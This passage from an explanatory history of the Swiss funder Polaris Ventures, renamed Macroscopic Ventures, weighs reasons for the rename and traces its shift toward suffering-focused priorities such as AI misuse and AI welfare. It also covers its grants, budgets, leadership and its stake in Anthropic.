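The organisation was still using the Polaris name in May 2024, when it gave money to New York University. Washington Square News (2024), the university's student newspaper, also called it Polaris Ventures on 19 September. The earliest dated use of the new name is in the EA Forum's entry on the Cooperative AI Foundation, last edited on 26 March 2025, which describes CERR as "now Macroscopic Ventures".

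The change most likely happened in the six months between those dates. The newspaper also quoted a statement of the organisation's aims, so the student reporter had probably seen material that still carried the Polaris name. If the reporter instead copied an outdated name from the university, the change could have been slightly earlier. The exact date should be in the Swiss gazette, since the commercial register now lists the organisation as Macroscopic Ventures.

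This was also only a change of name. The register number, legal form and four board members were still the same in June 2026, according to OnlineInfo.ch.

One possible reason is confusion with Polaris Partners, a venture capital firm in Boston. It was founded in 1996 and used to be called Polaris Venture Partners, the name used in Dan Primack's *Polaris Venture Partners closes new fund* (2011). Mass Investor Database's *PE/VC Polaris Partners* gives its web address as polarisventures.com. MapQuest lists a biotech and healthcare investor in Waltham, near Boston, as "Polaris Ventures", which is probably the same firm. A start-up founder who received an email from the Swiss organisation could reasonably have thought it came from the American one.

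But Polaris Partners, the Boston firm, was already well established in 2022, and a quick search would have found it. Confusion between the names explains the later change only if it caused more trouble than the board had expected. That could have happened as the organisation made more investments and dealt with more people who knew the Boston firm. There is no public sign that Polaris Partners objected to the name.

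Another possible reason is the press coverage of FTX. In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal and several crypto news sites named Polaris Ventures in reports about Ruairí Donnelly's cheap tokens. Anyone who looked up the organisation afterwards, such as a potential grantee or business partner, was likely to find those reports, and a new name would have made them harder to find.

The timing is weak evidence for this, because the organisation kept the Polaris name for at least another year and a half. It also kept Donnelly as president, although he was the main subject of the reports. A board that wanted to distance itself from the reports would have had good reason to act sooner and replace him. Macroscopic also gives 2019 as its founding year, so it does not present itself as a new organisation.

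The new name may also reflect a wider range of causes. "Macroscopic" means large enough to see with the naked eye, and it suggests an interest in the big picture. The organisation added animal protection to its statutes some time after June 2023. The statutes also contain the name, so the members could have approved both changes at one meeting, but the date of the animal clause is not known.

The simplest of these explanations is that the organisation wanted to avoid confusion with the Boston firm, which would have mattered more as it increased its investing. The evidence for this is circumstantial, and the board may have had several reasons or simply preferred the new name.

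### From future generations to all sentient beings

The organisation kept its mission when it became Polaris Ventures. CERR's statutes gave its aim as improving the quality of life of future generations, and the December 2023 version of the EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures* gives the same aim. By September 2024, however, the organisation was describing its goal as "compassion for all sentient beings", according to Washington Square News. Macroscopic now supports people helping to build "a future guided by reason and compassion".

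The wording therefore began to change while the organisation was still called Polaris Ventures. The 2024 version was also closer to the charter of the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), which refers to "sentient beings", than to CERR's statutes, which left out animals alive today. "Reason and compassion" is much vaguer and does not indicate that the organisation mainly funds work on AI.

In a 2025 job advertisement, *Operations Manager*, Macroscopic Ventures describes its values more specifically as "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism" and asks applicants to share them. Suffering-focused ethics gives special weight to preventing suffering, often more than to creating happiness. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Together they lead naturally to CLR's concern with s-risks.

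CERR's statutes did not mention suffering, so the advertisement was unusually open about the outlook behind the organisation's work. Macroscopic Ventures' advertisements from 2026 are less open. One describes a "value-aligned" team without naming the values, and another puts character and judgment ahead of skills. Macroscopic may have wanted to attract a wider range of applicants as it grew. It may also have thought that suffering-focused ethics needed more explanation than a job advertisement allows.

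The association's main aim under the statutes is still to help future generations. The new sentence says that it "may" also work for animal protection and the reduction of animal suffering, so this work is optional. The next sentence now refers to the association's "purposes" instead of its "purpose", so the drafters seem to have thought of animals as a separate aim. That makes sense, because a grant to improve conditions on today's farms would have been hard to justify as help for future generations.

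### What remained of CLR's priorities

CLR's two main concerns in 2020, conflict and malevolent people, are still among Macroscopic's priorities. The EA Forum wiki, as edited in April 2026, lists those priorities as conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and AI welfare. AI welfare concerns whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and what would follow if they did.

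The work on conflict still includes cooperative AI, the field that CERR began funding in 2021. The work on misuse includes compute governance and information security. Compute governance means controlling or monitoring access to the chips needed to train and run powerful AI systems. Information security would make it harder for a hostile group to steal such a system from its developer. Both could keep dangerous people away from powerful AI without anyone having to identify them in advance.

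David Althaus, the board's vice president, wrote the 2020 article on malevolence that the wiki recommends, together with Tobias Baumann. Fanaticism is a newer addition. A malevolent leader may enjoy hurting people or not care about their pain, while a fanatic may cause great suffering out of sincere devotion to a cause, so a test for cruelty in future leaders would miss many fanatics. Macroscopic writes of fanatical "ideologies" in its advertisements, which suggests that it is interested in movements and beliefs as well as individuals.

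AI welfare was not one of CLR's main concerns in 2020, though its staff had briefly looked into extending moral concern to more kinds of beings. AI welfare fits the older worry about s-risks because, if AI systems can suffer, a future with billions of them could contain enormous suffering even without war or malice.

Animal welfare is not on the wiki's list, but Macroscopic includes it in its own descriptions of its work. It was one of EAF's older causes, so the organisation has returned to an interest of the group it came from. Macroscopic also lists AI governance and policy in general, a wider field than conflict or misuse. Its past grantees include the Institute for Law and AI.

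### Grants and budgets since 2024

Polaris Ventures' best documented grant of this period is the $1 million it gave to NYU's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program. According to the program, this was part of a $6 million endowment it received in May 2024, and The Navigation Fund gave the other $5 million.

The program had started in autumn 2022 and became a permanent center with this money. It studies whether animals and AI systems are conscious, and what moral, legal and political status they should have. Jeff Sebo, the philosopher who leads it, also helped create the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The declaration is about the scientific evidence for consciousness in animals, and had 480 signatories by September 2024.

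An endowment lasts because the university invests the money and spends only part of the return. At a typical spending rate of 4 or 5% a year, Polaris's $1 million would fund $40,000 to $50,000 of work annually. That is less than one researcher's salary, but the funding could continue indefinitely.

The figures for 2025 conflict. The wiki puts Macroscopic's grants that year at around $30 million, while Macroscopic's own 2025 advertisement said it had set aside $30 million for grants and investments combined. The organisation's figure is the better guide to its plans, but it was a budget, not a record of spending. The wiki's editor may have taken the figure from the advertisement and overlooked the investments, or Macroscopic may have spent more than it had planned, with grants alone reaching $30 million.

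In 2026 the budget rose to as much as $100 million, again for grants and investments together, according to a Macroscopic Ventures job advertisement. The organisation expected to spend "significantly more" in later years. The division between grants and investments is not public, but it affects how much money will be available later, because successful investments can fund further grants.

These budgets suggest that Macroscopic has become much richer since February 2023, when Polaris reportedly had about $150 million. Spending $30 million in 2025 and $100 million in 2026 would have used most of that sum, and an organisation with little left would be unlikely to plan to spend more. Alternatively, some of the money may belong to other donors. The 2025 advertisement mentions "philanthropic partners", though these could be other charities that fund the same projects.

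### Staff and leadership

Macroscopic had 14 staff in 2026, and Donnelly was still its president that June.

Daniel Kestenholz, another board member, has become one of the main people running the organisation day to day. He was once a part-time analyst at CLR, and by 2025 he was Macroscopic's chief operating officer. The 2026 register data also include an entry for him in Zurich with the right to sign alone, which nobody had in 2023. The entries are undated, but this one is probably his latest, because the list seems to put each person's newest address first. If so, he is the only board member who can commit the organisation without a second signature.

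Jonas Vollmer, who is also on the board, works on the investments. The Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Jonas Vollmer* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten calling him a venture capitalist at Macroscopic. The blog presented the early investment in Anthropic as a practical example of successful forecasting about AI.

The organisation's legal affairs have also become more complicated. In 2026 it advertised for someone to manage its finances and compliance, at a salary of $130,000 to $200,000. The job covered charitable structures in several countries and new regulatory questions about investments in AI. Macroscopic may therefore work through legal entities besides the Swiss association, though the advertisement does not name any.

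### The stake in Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, five and a half years after CERR first invested in it. The company was worth about $60 billion when Astral Codex Ten wrote about Vollmer, and it put its own value at $380 billion after a funding round in February 2026.

Macroscopic's gain depends on how many shares it still has, which is not public. The wiki lists the two funding rounds among Macroscopic's "past investments", which could mean that it has sold the shares or only that it bought them in the past. Anthropic's total value is a poor guide to the value of an early stake, because the company has issued new shares in later rounds and each old share is now a smaller part of it.

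The listing makes any remaining shares easier to value and sell. Before it, Macroscopic would have needed a private buyer and perhaps the company's consent. Early investors often have to wait several months after a listing to sell, however, so the listing may not have brought in cash immediately. It also cannot have paid for most of the 2026 budget, which Macroscopic had announced by June. The organisation may have sold some shares privately before then or had other successful investments.

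A large remaining stake would make Macroscopic dependent on the price of a single asset, as CERR was in 2021, when most of its wealth was probably in FTX's token. It would also create a conflict of interest, because Macroscopic funds work on AI policy and AI welfare, and strict rules in either area could lower the value of an AI company. A reasonable argument for keeping the shares is that they would probably gain most if AI advanced quickly, which would give a funder worried about AI more money when it was most needed. But the same gains would also increase the funder's financial interest in a company whose risks it might need to help limit.
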